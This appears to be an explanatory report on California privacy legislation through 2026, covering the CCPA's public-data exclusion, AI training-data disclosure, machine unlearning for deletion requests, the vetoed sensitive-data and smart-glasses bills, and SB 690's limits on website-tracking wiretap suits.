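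- information from someone to whom the consumer disclosed it without restricting the audience.

Suppose a developer scrapes several pages about a woman in Fresno. The CCPA doesn't cover her public blog about her divorce, a newspaper article about her shop, or the county's record of her house purchase. It probably doesn't cover a friend's public post about her illness either, if she told the friend without asking for discretion. A post she wrote for a closed group is still personal information because she restricted its audience, and so is a customer file that hackers stole and posted online, because nobody made it available lawfully.

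The exclusion applies even to sensitive information, except biometric information that a business collects without the consumer's knowledge. If a chatbot repeats what she wrote about her divorce, she probably cannot use the CCPA to have it deleted. SB 435, the bill on scraped data from the previous section, would have removed only the last category in the list, so the CCPA still would not have covered her blog.

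She has a better argument when a company draws conclusions about her. In a 2022 opinion, California's Attorney General found that an inference used to build a consumer's profile can be personal information even if the business drew it from public facts. If a company used an AI system to predict her health from her blog and stored the prediction in her profile, it could not rely on the blog being public.

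### AB 2013: public summaries of training data

People cannot easily ask a company to delete their data from a model if they do not know what went into it. AB 2013, another 2024 law, partly addresses this by requiring developers of generative AI systems available to Californians to publish a summary of the data they used to develop them. The requirement took effect on January 1, 2026, and covers systems released or substantially modified since the start of 2022, with exemptions for some security, aviation and defence systems.

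The summary must describe the sources or owners of the datasets, roughly how many data points they contain, when the developer collected them, and whether it bought or licensed any. It must also disclose whether they contain copyrighted material, synthetic data or personal information. AB 2013 uses the CCPA's definition of personal information, so a developer that trained only on public web pages could report that it used none, even if those pages named millions of people.

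Even a full summary would not show whether the data included a particular person's record. Kelley Drye's *Newsom Signs Trio of New Privacy Laws with Potentially Big Implications* (2025) covers a law that requires data brokers to make disclosures about generative AI developers, but those disclosures do not trace individuals either.

xAI, which develops the chatbot Grok, sued to block AB 2013 on December 29, 2025. It argued that the law takes trade secrets without compensation, compels speech in breach of the First Amendment, and is too vague. In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal, of the federal court in Los Angeles, refused to suspend the law while the case continued. He found that xAI had described its trade secrets too generally to show that the required summary would expose them. The ruling was preliminary and did not decide whether the law is constitutional. Developers can take some comfort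 from it all the same, because it suggests that a summary can be fairly general.

### Whether any 2026 privacy bill regulates training

SB 923, AB 883 and AB 2561 do not regulate AI training directly. Venable and Frankfurt Kurnit describe no rule on training in the other privacy bills they summarise.

AB 1159, a student privacy law that neither firm lists, does regulate the use of personal data to train AI. It revises California's existing privacy laws for online services used in schools and preschools. It also extends their protections to students in higher education, according to the California Assembly's *AB 1159 (Addis)* (2026). Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, which sponsored the bill, says in *Governor signs PRC-Sponsored AB 1159 into law* (2026) that it "puts hard limits" on training with college students' data. The higher-education provisions start on July 1, 2027.

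Those limits changed as the bill moved through the legislature. In January, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed letting companies train generative AI on student data only if it was deidentified, meaning they could no longer reasonably link it to a particular student. Another version before the final one, which CalMatters summarises, prohibited companies from training generative AI or developing other AI systems with information that their school services create or gather. That version applied to services designed or marketed for school purposes, so it would have covered a tutoring app sold to schools, but probably not a general chatbot that a student used at home to write an essay.

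Broader proposals have failed. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2877* (2024) would have amended the CCPA to require consent before a developer trained AI on the data of children under 16. AB 412 would have required generative AI developers to document the copyrighted works in their training data and help copyright holders find out whether their work was included, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 412 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2026). LegiScan's *Bill Text* (2026) shows that the bill stalled in committee on August 13, 2026. CalPrivacy's regulations, covered in a later section, require risk assessments for some kinds of training.

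### What a deletion request means for a trained model

Suppose the retailer in the previous section has used its customer's record, including the income estimate it bought, to train a model that predicts which customers will buy again. The customer then asks the retailer to delete her data.

If the model is a simple formula that weights income, past orders and location, the retailer probably does not have to change it. Her record shifted the weights very slightly, but nobody can recover her income from them, so AB 1008 does not obviously apply. Some other prediction methods keep the original records and compare each new customer with the most similar old ones. Such a model contains her record, which the retailer has to remove.

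Deletion is harder with a language model. Suppose the retailer also trained a customer service chatbot on its customer files, and the chatbot will reveal her estimated income in response to certain questions. The CCPA requires the retailer to delete the information from its records, but neither the CCPA nor SB 923 explains how to delete it from a model. CalPrivacy's regulations allow a business to comply by permanently erasing the information from its existing systems, apart from backups, or by deidentifying or aggregating it. The retailer could try four things.

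The law requires removing her data from the dataset, because a training file is a record like any other. This keeps her data out of the next model but does not change the current one.

The retailer can **filter the chatbot's answers** with software that blocks any containing her details. This is quick and cheap, but the information stays in the model. The filter also needs some of her data to recognise it. SB 923's suppression record might cover that, though lawmakers seem to have had incoming files in mind. Filtering does not work for a model whose weights the public can download, because users can run it without the filter.

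**Retraining the model without her record** removes the record's influence completely, but it may be far too expensive to do for each request. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule et al., 2021) proposes reducing the cost by dividing the data into separate parts, or shards, training a small model on each, and combining their predictions. With 100 shards, one deletion requires retraining only one of the 100 small models. The saving shrinks as requests accumulate. If 100 requests arrive together and are spread randomly across the shards, about 63 of the models will need retraining. The method also suits prediction models better than large language models, which learn much of their ability from training on all the data together.

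**Machine unlearning** changes a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data, without retraining it from the beginning. Training makes a model more likely to produce the passages it learns from. A common unlearning method reverses this for the passages the model should forget, while further training on other data is meant to preserve its general ability. Ideally, the result is indistinguishable from a model trained without the deleted data.

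### How well unlearning works

Tests of unlearning have found large gaps between what a model reveals in ordinary use and what it still contains. *MUSE* (Shi, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested eight methods on language models that had learned from news articles or the Harry Potter books. Most reduced the models' ability to repeat the text or answer questions about it, but all except one left strong signs of whether a passage had been in the training data. The methods also made the models worse at other tasks and worked poorly when deletion requests came one after another. That is a serious weakness for a business, which would receive requests all year.

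Forgotten information can also come back by accident. Companies often round a model's parameters to fewer digits (quantization) so that it runs on cheaper hardware. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined unlearning methods designed to preserve the model's general ability. Before rounding, the models kept on average 21% of the knowledge they should have lost. After rounding to four bits, they kept 83%, because the methods had changed the parameters so little that rounding erased many of the changes. A retailer could test its chatbot, find that the income estimate was gone, and then accidentally restore it by rounding the model's parameters.

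More thorough methods require more computing. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) first applied ordinary unlearning, then trained a partly scrambled copy of the model to imitate the unlearned one. The copy picked up the model's visible behaviour but much less of the hidden knowledge. In their tests, it resisted attempts to recover that knowledge about as well as a model retrained on filtered data, and it took 60–80% as much computing to produce. That could be worthwhile for a large batch of deletion requests, but hardly for a single customer's request.

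*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Cooper, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2024) argues that policymakers should distinguish between removing information from a model and suppressing it in the model's output. It also warns that removal does not guarantee suppression, because a model can infer facts that were not in its training data. The retailer's chatbot might correctly guess the customer's income from her postcode, even if it had never been trained on her record.

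Erasing information under the CCPA seems to mean removing it, which unlearning methods do not achieve if they leave most of it recoverable. Deidentification may be a more realistic standard for a language model, because it depends on whether anyone could reasonably link the information to a particular person. A retailer could try to meet that standard by deleting a customer's data from the dataset, filtering the current chatbot, testing whether it still reveals her details, and leaving her data out of the next version. If the chatbot still revealed her income under ordinary questioning, AB 1008 would make it hard for the retailer to claim it had deleted that information. High cost would be a poor defence, because the CCPA's allowance for disproportionate effort applies to notifying third parties, not to deleting data from a business's own records.

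Regulators have gone further when a company broke the law to get its training data. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, settled a case against Everalbum, a California photo app that had misled users about facial recognition and kept the photos of people who had deactivated their accounts. Everalbum had to delete those photos and the models and algorithms it had developed with users' photos or videos.

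## AB 1542 and the smart-glasses bill: the privacy bills Newsom vetoed

Governor Newsom vetoed AB 1542 on September 27, 2026. The bill would have prohibited businesses from selling or sharing Californians' sensitive personal information. A company can therefore still sell a record of someone's movements or illnesses to a data broker or an AI developer, unless that person has told it not to. Three days later, Newsom vetoed SB 1130, which would have required smart glasses to signal when they are recording.

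### The right to limit the use of sensitive data

Besides the right to opt out of sale and sharing, which applies to all personal information, consumers have a right under Proposition 24 to limit how a business uses their sensitive data. A business that uses sensitive data beyond a short list of purposes must tell consumers about this right and put a link for it on its homepage. Once a consumer uses the right, the business may use her sensitive data only to:

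- provide the goods or services she requested, as an average customer would expect;
- protect security and prevent fraud;
- show non-personalised advertising during her current visit, and for similar short-term uses;
- carry out routine work such as managing accounts and processing orders;
- maintain and improve the quality or safety of its own products;
- do anything else that CalPrivacy's regulations allow.

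Suppose a weather app collects a user's precise location. If she tells the company to limit how it uses that location, the app can still show her the local forecast, but the company may not sell her location to an advertising network or use it to work out where she worships. The company would need her consent to do either again.

The right does not cover sensitive data that a business collects or processes "without the purpose of inferring characteristics about a consumer", according to GovBuddy's copy of the statute. For example, a courier that uses a customer's exact location only to deliver a parcel can treat that location as ordinary personal information.

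The main weakness of the right is that people have to find each company and ask. *Sensitive personal information* (2026), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of AB 1542, cites a Consumer Reports study of 709 volunteers, which found that 186,892 companies had sent Facebook data about them, with an average of 2,230 companies per person. Nobody is going to send that many requests, though the study counted data of all kinds and so does not show how widely companies share sensitive data.

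### What AB 1542 would have changed

Assemblymember Chris Ward introduced AB 1542 on January 5. Its one-sentence central provision would have prohibited businesses and the companies that process data for them from selling sensitive data to third parties or sharing it with them. Consumers would have kept the right to limit a company's own uses of the data.

The January text had no exception for consent. Oakland Privacy, which supported the bill, told the committee that the ban would apply whether or not a consumer agreed to the sale.

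The Senate amended the bill twice, according to the versions at CalMatters. On June 25 it made the ban subject to two provisions in the CCPA's definitions, one on selling and one on sharing. The selling provision covers cases in which a consumer uses or directs a business to intentionally disclose her information. The sharing provision looks like a drafting mistake, because it only let companies tell each other that someone had opted out. On August 21 the Senate replaced it with the sharing provision that covers disclosures the consumer directs. That amendment also let commercial credit reporting agencies sell a business owner's social security number, solely to identify which business the person owns.

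The exceptions for directed disclosures made little difference, because the CCPA's definitions of "sell" and "share" exclude disclosures that the consumer directs, and AB 1542 used those defined terms from the start. The January text would already have allowed a health app to send a patient's records to a specialist at her request. Only the exception for social security numbers was clearly new.

The ban did not mention consent, but a provision in the same section lets a business resume other uses of sensitive data once the consumer "provides consent". A company would therefore have had a weak argument that a user who taps "Allow" when asked whether it may sell her location has directed it to disclose her location.

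The Assembly passed AB 1542 42–19 on May 27, one vote more than the 41 it needed. The Senate passed it 31–4 on August 28, and the Assembly accepted the amendments 44–19 two days later. The legislature can override a veto with a two-thirds vote in each house. In the Assembly that takes 54 votes, ten more than the bill received there in August.

### The case for a ban

Consumer Reports, the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy and Asian Americans Advancing Justice Southern California sponsored the bill. Ward was mainly concerned about location data. He said companies were selling records of people's visits to protests, reproductive health clinics, places of worship and shelters, and that federal agencies, including Immigration and Customs Enforcement, had bought such data to monitor and detain people without the usual legal safeguards.

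CalPrivacy supported the bill too. A staff memo to the agency's board, *Legislative Update and Authorization of Agency Positions on Pending Legislation* (Mahoney, 2026), cited four cases that the Federal Trade Commission brought in 2024 against location data companies. The companies had sold data that tracked people to medical clinics and places of worship, and brokers had combined it with other records into detailed profiles. One of the companies, InMarket, later registered opposition to AB 1542.

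In a letter to legislators, CalPrivacy described a Texas broker that sold the contact details of millions of people with Alzheimer's disease and other conditions. Scammers could use that data to target people with memory loss. The broker also traded lists of people sorted by age, perceived race and political views.

These cases show that the trade exists and that the data is dangerous in the wrong hands. They also show that regulators can already punish some of this trade, but only after the data has been sold. A coalition of privacy groups stressed that nobody can retrieve it by then.

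The coalition also argued for a ban instead of a consent requirement because consent forms rarely list who will receive the data and people often have to agree to them before they can use a product at all. It added that people see so many requests that their answers mean little.

### What opponents said California would lose

Opponents warned that the ban would stop useful services as well as harmful sales. The California Chamber of Commerce's *AB 1542 (Ward) Sensitive Personal Information* (2026), a June letter from a coalition of 11 business groups, gives examples. A car might be unable to transmit its location after a crash, and merchants might be unable to compare signals that reveal stolen accounts. Relief agencies could lose data on where people had fled after a disaster, and researchers could lose data on outbreaks.

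The coalition also described a small clothing shop that advertises online and wants to know whether people who saw its ad then visited. An independent measurement firm can find out by comparing the phones that displayed the ad with those that later entered the shop. Without one, the shop would have to trust figures from the platform that sold it the ad.

In a letter of September 8, the Network Advertising Initiative (2026), a trade association for advertising technology companies, asked Newsom to veto AB 1542. It argued that targeted health advertising encourages people to seek screening and treatment, and that location-based advertising pays for free apps. It also said the ban would favour the largest technology companies, which need to buy less data because they can target advertisements with data they collect themselves. This criticism is fair, because AB 1542 did not restrict how companies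 use sensitive data they collect themselves.

The committee's staff had replied in April to the coalition's earlier objections. They noted that "sharing" in the CCPA refers only to advertising and concluded that the ban would not affect fraud prevention or disaster relief. But the bill also prohibited selling, and merchants who pool customer data in return for fraud warnings could be selling it, even if no money changes hands.

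The enrolled bill, the final version sent to the governor, would probably have applied to the main examples as follows:

| Disclosure of sensitive data | Result under the enrolled bill | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A car sends its location to emergency services after a crash | Allowed | No sale, and no advertising |
| A cloud company stores a shop's customer records | Allowed | The cloud company is a service provider, not a third party |
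| A phone company gives location data to a relief agency for nothing | Allowed | No sale, and no advertising |
| Merchants pool identity and location data to detect fraud | Unclear | The warnings they receive in return may be payment |
| An app sells location data to a firm that measures shop visits | Prohibited | Sale to a third party |
| A health site sends visitors' data to an advertising network, with their consent | Probably prohibited | Consent alone does not seem to be enough |
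| A commercial credit agency sells an owner's social security number to link her to her company | Allowed | The August exception |

The amendments changed only the last result. The CCPA's definitions had already dealt with the crash, the cloud company and the free transfer to a relief agency. The two advertising examples remained because the sponsors wanted to end that use of sensitive data.

The doubt about fraud prevention was a real flaw in the bill. A company could have argued that the ban did not cover identity checks, because the section containing it exempts sensitive data that is not used to infer a consumer's characteristics. But if that exemption already protected identity checks, the special exception for social security numbers would hardly have been necessary. The right to limit expressly allows security uses, and the legislature could have written the same exception into the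 ban.

The Chamber's coalition and the Network Advertising Initiative both suggested requiring opt-in consent instead, which would have barred a company from selling sensitive data until the consumer agreed. The coalition said it was still considering whether this change would resolve its concerns.

### The veto of AB 1542

In his message, which CalMatters reproduces, Newsom wrote that he supported Ward's goal but called a categorical ban "a step too far" (also quoted in Law360's *Calif. Governor Vetoes Broad Ban On Sensitive Data Sales*). He pointed out that companies must already let consumers limit the sharing of their sensitive data, and he worried about unintended consequences "if consumers are removed entirely from the decision process".

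That description is slightly overstated, because consumers could still have directed a company to disclose their data. But they could not have approved an ordinary sale to an advertiser, the choice the advertising groups wanted to preserve. The message did not address the supporters' main argument, that people cannot exercise a right against companies they have never heard of.

Newsom also objected to the cost, which the state budget did not include. CalPrivacy expected to spend $536,000 in the first year and $520,000 a year after that, mainly on a lawyer and a technology specialist. The state's Department of Justice might have spent a similar amount, and the cost to the courts was unknown. Because the known costs were small, his objection to the ban itself probably mattered more.

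Matt Schwartz, a policy analyst at Consumer Reports, called the veto "a gift to data brokers, scammers, and spammy marketers" in the group's *California governor vetoes bill banning the sale of sensitive consumer data*. He said the group looked forward to working with policymakers next session. An opt-in bill would meet Newsom's objection about choice but would rely on the consent requests that the vetoed bill's supporters consider meaningless.

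Another possibility is a narrower ban, such as the model law published by Consumer Reports, which would prohibit only the sale of precise location data. Ward's AB 322 would also have banned such sales. CalPrivacy's board voted to support the bill in 2025, and it was still pending in April 2026.

### Limits in other states

California now gives sensitive data weaker protection than most states with a general privacy law. As of March, 19 other states had such a law, according to the Assembly committee's analysis. Sixteen of them required companies to get consent before selling or sharing sensitive data, while California lets companies sell it until the consumer objects.

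Maryland goes further than those 16 states. Its 2024 privacy law bans the sale of sensitive data outright, and CalPrivacy's staff used it as the model when they recommended supporting AB 1542. Oregon's ban, passed in 2025, is narrower. It covers data that locates a person or their device within a radius of 1,750 feet, but not every other kind of sensitive data.

Connecticut, Delaware, New Jersey and Virginia followed in 2026. Consumer Reports describes their new laws as "banning or heavily restricting" the sale of certain sensitive information, so they do not all match Maryland's. In its letter, CalPrivacy named both New Jersey and Maryland as states that prohibit the sale of sensitive personal information.

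These laws weaken the argument that a ban would be unworkable, because national companies already have to stop some sales in six states. They do not show whether the benefits are worth the lost services, because most are too new and a ban on selling location data is weak evidence of the effects of a ban that also covers health, religion and ethnicity.

### What the ban would have meant for AI

AB 1542 did not mention AI, but the committee's staff noted that developers' demand for training data was making personal information more valuable. The ban would have restricted one source of that data, purchases from other companies:

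| Use of sensitive data | Current law | Under AB 1542 |
|---|---|---|
| A fitness app sells heart-rate histories to a developer that trains a model to predict illness | Allowed unless the user has objected | Prohibited |
| A photo app sells face scans to a facial recognition company | Allowed unless the user has objected | Prohibited |
| A broker sells location histories to a firm that scores people | Allowed unless the consumer has objected | Prohibited |
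| A contractor runs facial recognition for a shop and uses the scans for nothing else | Allowed with the required contract | Allowed with the required contract |
| A chatbot company trains its own model on users' health questions | Allowed, subject to the right to limit | No change |
| A developer scrapes people's public posts about their illnesses | Generally outside the CCPA | No change |

The first two prohibitions might have had a gap. A developer could have argued that the section did not cover its data because it was training a model on many people's records, not inferring anything about a particular consumer. That argument would have been stronger for a speech recognition system trained on voice recordings than for a model that predicts illness.

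The ban would have offered less protection against software that infers sensitive facts from ordinary data. Deirdre Mulligan, a UC Berkeley professor, told the committee in March that companies can use machine learning to draw compromising inferences from seemingly harmless information. Under AB 1542, a profiling firm could still have bought a woman's shopping history and predicted that she was pregnant. It probably could not have sold the prediction, because it would be health information.

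With AB 1542 vetoed, consumers have to rely on the right to limit and the right to opt out of sales. They can also ask brokers to delete their data through DROP.

The right to limit covers a company's training of its own models, which AB 1542 would not have covered. Suppose a woman discusses her depression with a chatbot and then tells the company to limit its use of her sensitive data. The company can still use what she wrote to answer her, but not to target advertisements or build a profile of her health.

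It is less clear whether the company can train on the conversation. It could argue that training improves its own service, which is a permitted purpose. Training a different product, such as a model that predicts insurance claims, would be harder to justify. The CCPA recognises "internal research for technological development" as a business purpose elsewhere, but does not include it among the purposes exempt from the right to limit.

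Under the CCPA, a private conversation with a chatbot is sensitive only if it reveals sensitive information, so a conversation about depression is sensitive, while one about a holiday is ordinary personal information. The law also treats the contents of a person's mail, email and text messages as sensitive, but not when the business is the intended recipient, and a chatbot company is the intended recipient of what its users type.

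### SB 1130 and smart glasses

AB 1542 concerned data that companies already hold, while SB 1130, by Senator Eloise Gómez Reyes, concerned smart glasses, a new way of collecting it. Smart glasses have a camera and microphones built into an ordinary-looking frame, and many models include an AI assistant. EssilorLuxottica, which makes Meta's glasses, sold more than 7 million pairs in 2025. It planned to raise production to almost 20 million by the end of 2026, according to the Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee's *Invasion of privacy* (2026).

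Reyes wanted to stop people from secretly recording others. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cited a *Wired* report about influencers who wear Meta's glasses on beaches and in nightlife districts to film their attempts to pick up women. The bill would not have stopped most of that filming, because its consent rule applied only inside offices and shops, and only where people reasonably expect privacy, such as in a changing room or a doctor's office. It would still have required the influencers' glasses to signal clearly when they were recording.

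The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 1130* (2026), would have:

- made it a crime to record someone in such a place with a wearable device without their explicit consent;
- made it a crime to disable a device's recording signal;
- banned the sale and use of technology for disabling the signal;
- required every wearable recording device sold from January 1, 2028 to have a light, sound or other signal that a reasonable person nearby would notice.

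Either crime could have led to a year in jail and a $1,500 fine. Knowingly breaking the rules on devices would have carried a civil penalty of up to $2,500. The bill exempted assistive technology for people with disabilities, police body cameras and ordinary wireless headphones. It would not have let people sue over secret recordings.

SB 1130 would have had a limited effect on AI features. It covered sound or video that a device stored or sent to another person, but not temporary processing. Glasses that translated a sign and immediately discarded the image would not have counted as recording. If the glasses sent the image to the manufacturer's servers for its AI to interpret, that might have counted, depending on whether the manufacturer was another "person". The bill also did not ban using facial recognition to identify strangers.

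The Assembly passed the bill 57–14 on August 30, and the Senate accepted the final version 29–10 the next day. TechNet opposed it, arguing that existing laws already cover unlawful recording. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Out, damned spot! Precautionary regulation could threaten the future of wearable AI* objected that someone who made the same recording with a phone would not violate the bill. Together, these arguments make a poor defence of secret recording, since the existing laws TechNet had in mind also apply to phones. But they do suggest that the new crime would have added less than the requirement for a visible or audible signal.

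Newsom's veto message made a similar point about existing law, but his main objection was to the bill's definition of a wearable recording device. *Newsom agrees smart glasses need privacy rules* (Sataua, 2026) reports that he thought the definition could include smartwatches and other everyday devices and create "significant confusion and unintended consequences". The bill's text supports his concern, since it covered almost anything worn on the body that can record sound or video or transmit it to another device, including a smartwatch with a microphone.

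A narrower definition, perhaps limited to devices with cameras, could have avoided the problem. Newsom agreed that reports of invasive uses "demand a legislative response", but his office would not tell Sataua whether he would sign a narrower bill. Austin (2026) reported in the Associated Press article *Newsom vetoes measure that would have penalized the use of smart glasses* that Reyes said SB 1130 would have helped the state respond to the technology's rapid growth.

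For now, Californians rely largely on manufacturers to warn them when smart glasses are recording. Meta's glasses flash a small white light when the wearer takes a photo or video, and the second-generation models turn off the camera if they detect that the light is blocked. Other states have begun to regulate the glasses. Louisiana passed a law in 2026 that requires wearers to tell the people they are talking to when the glasses are recording or transcribing, with some exceptions. In October, a Pennsylvania House committee approved a bill that would require a visible signal and prohibit the glasses from identifying strangers by their biometric data.

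## SB 690: fewer private lawsuits over website tracking

SB 690, which Newsom signed three days after vetoing AB 1542, changes who can sue when a website passes on data about its visitors. From January 1, 2027, only the Attorney General can bring one common kind of tracking claim against private companies under California's wiretap law. Consumers can still bring other claims under that law, including over AI tools that answer or analyse customers' calls.

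### How a wiretap law came to cover websites

The legislature passed the California Invasion of Privacy Act (CIPA) in 1967 because new devices were making it easier to listen in on private conversations. CIPA is part of the Penal Code, but it also lets people sue. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 690 (Caballero)* (2026), an analysis for legislators, identifies three sections that plaintiffs use against websites:

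- § 631 prohibits wiretapping, which includes reading or trying to learn the contents of a communication in transit without everyone's consent. It also covers anyone who helps.
- § 632 prohibits recording or eavesdropping on a confidential communication without everyone's consent.
- § 638.51 prohibits installing or using a pen register, or a similar "trap and trace device", without a court order.

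A traditional pen register recorded the numbers dialled from a phone line, but not what anyone said. A trap and trace device did the same for incoming calls. In 1979, the US Supreme Court held that police use of a pen register was not a "search" under the Constitution, and Congress responded in 1986 with a law on the devices. California added § 638.51 in 2015. Lawmakers wanted to give police and judges clear rules for court orders, and they did not discuss websites.

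But the 2015 law defines a pen register as any "device or process" that records "dialing, routing, addressing, or signaling information", and the ban applies to "any person", not just the police. Plaintiffs' lawyers argued that this definition covers website tracking. When someone opens a page, her browser sends the site her IP address, which tells the site where to send the page. Many sites also contain an analytics script or a tracking pixel, which is an invisible image on another company's server. Either one makes her browser contact the other company, which then gets her IP address and can often recognise her on later visits. The lawyers argued that the IP address is addressing information, that the tracker is a process that records it, and that a site using a tracker without a court order has therefore installed an illegal pen register.

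Most federal judges in California have let these claims proceed. They generally follow *Greenley v. Kochava* (2023), in which a data broker's code collected location data from the users of other companies' apps. The court held that such software could be a "process". In *Shah v. Fandom* (2024), another court applied the same reasoning to a gaming site that let advertising and analytics companies collect its visitors' IP addresses. Fandom argued that people voluntarily disclose their IP address to every site they visit, but the court replied that this does not mean they agree to disclose it to third parties. The court recognised that its ruling could "unsettle the basic operating rules of the Internet" but left it to the legislature to narrow the law.

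State trial courts have mostly dismissed the claims, either because they think the section concerns telephones or because no website can work without IP addresses. The law firm Finnegan describes a May 2026 ruling for the technology company NetScout in which the judge pointed out that the rules for obtaining a court order refer to attaching the device to a "telephone line".

Two state appeals courts took up the question in cases against Variety and Reuters, according to the law firm ZwillGen. In a tentative ruling in *Variety Media, LLC v. Superior Court*, the California Court of Appeal sided with Variety but would let the plaintiff rewrite his complaint. The committee's staff found both readings of § 638.51 reasonable but preferred the federal judges' view. Courts had already applied the federal pen register law to internet communications before California copied much of its wording.

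### $5,000 per violation

A plaintiff who wins a CIPA case can recover $5,000 per violation or three times their actual losses, whichever is greater, and does not have to show any losses.

At $5,000 per violation, one violation for each of a site's 10,000 California visitors would come to $50 million. The Alliance for Legal Fairness, the business coalition that sponsored SB 690, said companies could owe at least $5,000 for every visit. If so, the same site would owe at least $150 million if each person visited three times.

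No site is likely to pay that much, because a single visitor can claim only for her own visits. To claim for all 10,000 people, her lawyers need a judge to certify the case as a class action, and *CIPA Tracking Cases Hit Class Certification* (Kiefer, Landis and Thomassen, 2026) describes substantial obstacles to that. The *Los Angeles Times* faced billions of dollars in potential damages over three trackers. It settled for $3.85 million, according to Law360's *LA Times Gets OK For $3.85M Privacy Deal With Web Visitors*. A state court threw out a nearly identical claim against another company three weeks before a federal judge approved that deal in June 2026, according to the law firm Spencer Fane.

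The large theoretical figure still gives plaintiffs' lawyers leverage. Senator Anna Caballero, who wrote SB 690, said these lawyers prey on small businesses and nonprofits that cannot afford a court case but can afford to settle "for a couple thousand dollars". Asking visitors for consent did not clearly remove the risk, because the exceptions to § 638.51, including the one for consent, apply only to providers of communications services. However, the judge in *Shah* seemed to assume that a visitor's consent would be enough.

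Rijo (2026), in *California lawmakers pass SB 690, cutting CIPA tracking lawsuits*, reports that filings under § 638.51 rose from about 600 to nearly 4,000 after February 2025. In its letter to legislators, the Alliance gives the same numbers but describes them more loosely as lawsuits against California businesses, and adds that "significant numbers" of current suits also use §§ 631 and 632. The numbers are best read as a running total of CIPA lawsuits from a group that wanted the law changed. They exclude demand letters, which the Alliance put in the tens of thousands, and do not show how many suits succeeded.

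The Alliance's examples do support its complaint about mass filing. One Los Angeles lawyer pursued about 40 plumbing, heating and air-conditioning companies around Sacramento. The plaintiff in every case was another lawyer, and neither lawyer had been a customer of the companies. The Alliance also said that a handful of firms had filed 70% of the lawsuits.

### What SB 690 changes

SB 690 amends only § 637.2, the section that gives people the right to sue. Under the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 690* (2026), only the Attorney General can sue a "private actor" for violating § 638.51 through conduct on a website or app. The change also applies to some pending lawsuits.

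| Lawsuit | Effect of SB 690 |
|---|---|
| In March 2027, a visitor sues a shop because a tracker on its site recorded her IP address | Barred |
| She filed the same claim in March 2025, and it is still pending | Barred retroactively |
| She filed it in November 2024, and it is still pending | Can continue |
| She sues a public transport agency over a tracker on its website | Can continue |
| She sues the shop under § 631 because the tracker also captured her searches | Can continue |

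The fourth row follows from the words "private actor" in the final text, which exclude public agencies from the bill's protection. The Alliance had named the Los Angeles transit authority among the targets of these lawsuits, but agencies like it must rely on any other defences they have.

The dates in the table assume that SB 690's "operative date" is January 1, 2027. Sourcepoint notes that the bill never defines this term, although the two-year period for pending lawsuits runs back from it. It most likely means the day the law takes effect. The committee's analysis gives January 1, 2027 as the operative date, and *California Curbs CIPA “Pen Register” Suits* (2026), a post by the law firm Goodwin, reads the bill the same way, as covering suits filed on or after January 1, 2025. If the Alliance's figures are roughly right, most of the nearly 4,000 lawsuits were filed within that period, though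 most of the first 600 were filed before it.

Plaintiffs may argue that the state cannot constitutionally cancel claims they have already filed. That argument looks hard to win, because California courts have long let the legislature withdraw a right to sue that exists only by statute, provided it does so before the case reaches final judgment. The committee expected such challenges and added a clause that keeps the rest of the law in force if a court strikes down the retroactive part.

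Using a pen register without a court order remains a crime, and the law firm Nixon Peabody (2026) stresses that SB 690 does not make the underlying conduct legal. The Attorney General can seek the same $5,000 per violation that private plaintiffs could. But the Alliance told legislators that the Attorney General had never used CIPA against online activity, so websites may face little enforcement of § 638.51 from January. If the appeals courts decide that the section does not cover trackers, the Attorney General will not be able to enforce it against websites for using them.

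### The broader exemption that lawmakers dropped

The first version of SB 690, from February 2025, would have gone much further. It would have exempted any "commercial business purpose" from §§ 631 and 632, the pen register ban, and a section on recording mobile phone calls. That term covered any processing of personal information that served a "business purpose" under the CCPA or was subject to the CCPA's opt-out rights.

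The Senate passed that version 35–0 in June 2025. Senators had already removed a clause that would have made it retroactive, according to Potomac Law's *A California Invasion of Privacy Act Litigation Sanity Check*. The bill then stalled in the Assembly for a year.

When the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection took up SB 690 on July 1, 2026, its staff called the exemption "too blunt". The exemption was not limited to websites, so a company with a commercial reason could have secretly recorded private conversations. It would also have removed both criminal and civil liability.

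Opponents warned that companies could spy on people just to train AI. Their concern was reasonable, because the CCPA's list of business purposes includes internal research and improvements to a company's own services. An AI company that recorded calls to improve its software could have tried to claim either purpose.

Caballero agreed to replace the whole bill with the limit on pen register lawsuits. The committee also made the bill retroactive again. As a result, the final law protects companies against fewer kinds of claim than the Senate's version but gives them more help with existing lawsuits. The Assembly passed the bill 66–0 on August 28, and the Senate accepted the changes 39–0 the same day.

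### Small businesses and large trackers

Business groups argued that the CCPA and its opt-out rights, not a wiretap law, should govern online tracking. The Alliance said that the legislature had deliberately avoided Europe's opt-in system, in which people click "I agree" without thinking. It also argued that CIPA lawsuits mainly benefit lawyers. In 64 class actions related to health care, attorneys' fees averaged more than $2 million per case, while payments to class members averaged $17.67 each. The News/Media Alliance welcomed the bill as relief for news publishers in *Governor Newsom Signs CIPA Fix Into Law* (2026).

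Privacy groups replied that an opt-out does little against companies that visitors do not know about. Oakland Privacy gave the example of someone shopping for a television on Best Buy's website. The shopper's opt-out controls what Best Buy does but does not necessarily apply to an advertising company whose pixel is on the page. CCPA regulations require the site to pass the request on, but the committee's staff doubted that this works well in online advertising auctions, which can send a visitor's details to hundreds of companies while a page loads.

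Another problem with relying on the CCPA is that many of the small businesses in the Alliance's examples are probably below its size thresholds, so their visitors have no right under it to opt out. From January, those visitors cannot bring a pen register claim either.

The privacy groups' warnings were mostly about the earlier version of SB 690. They cited a CalMatters investigation that found California's health insurance exchange had sent information to LinkedIn about whether people were pregnant, blind or transgender. The final law does not legalise this sharing, and the people affected can still try to sue under § 631.

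The final law shields both small businesses and large technology companies from lawsuits, according to *How Silicon Valley used Main Street’s outrage against California privacy law* (Ortiz, 2026). The change is not limited to small businesses or to the sites that install trackers, so the advertising companies and data brokers that collect the data benefit too.

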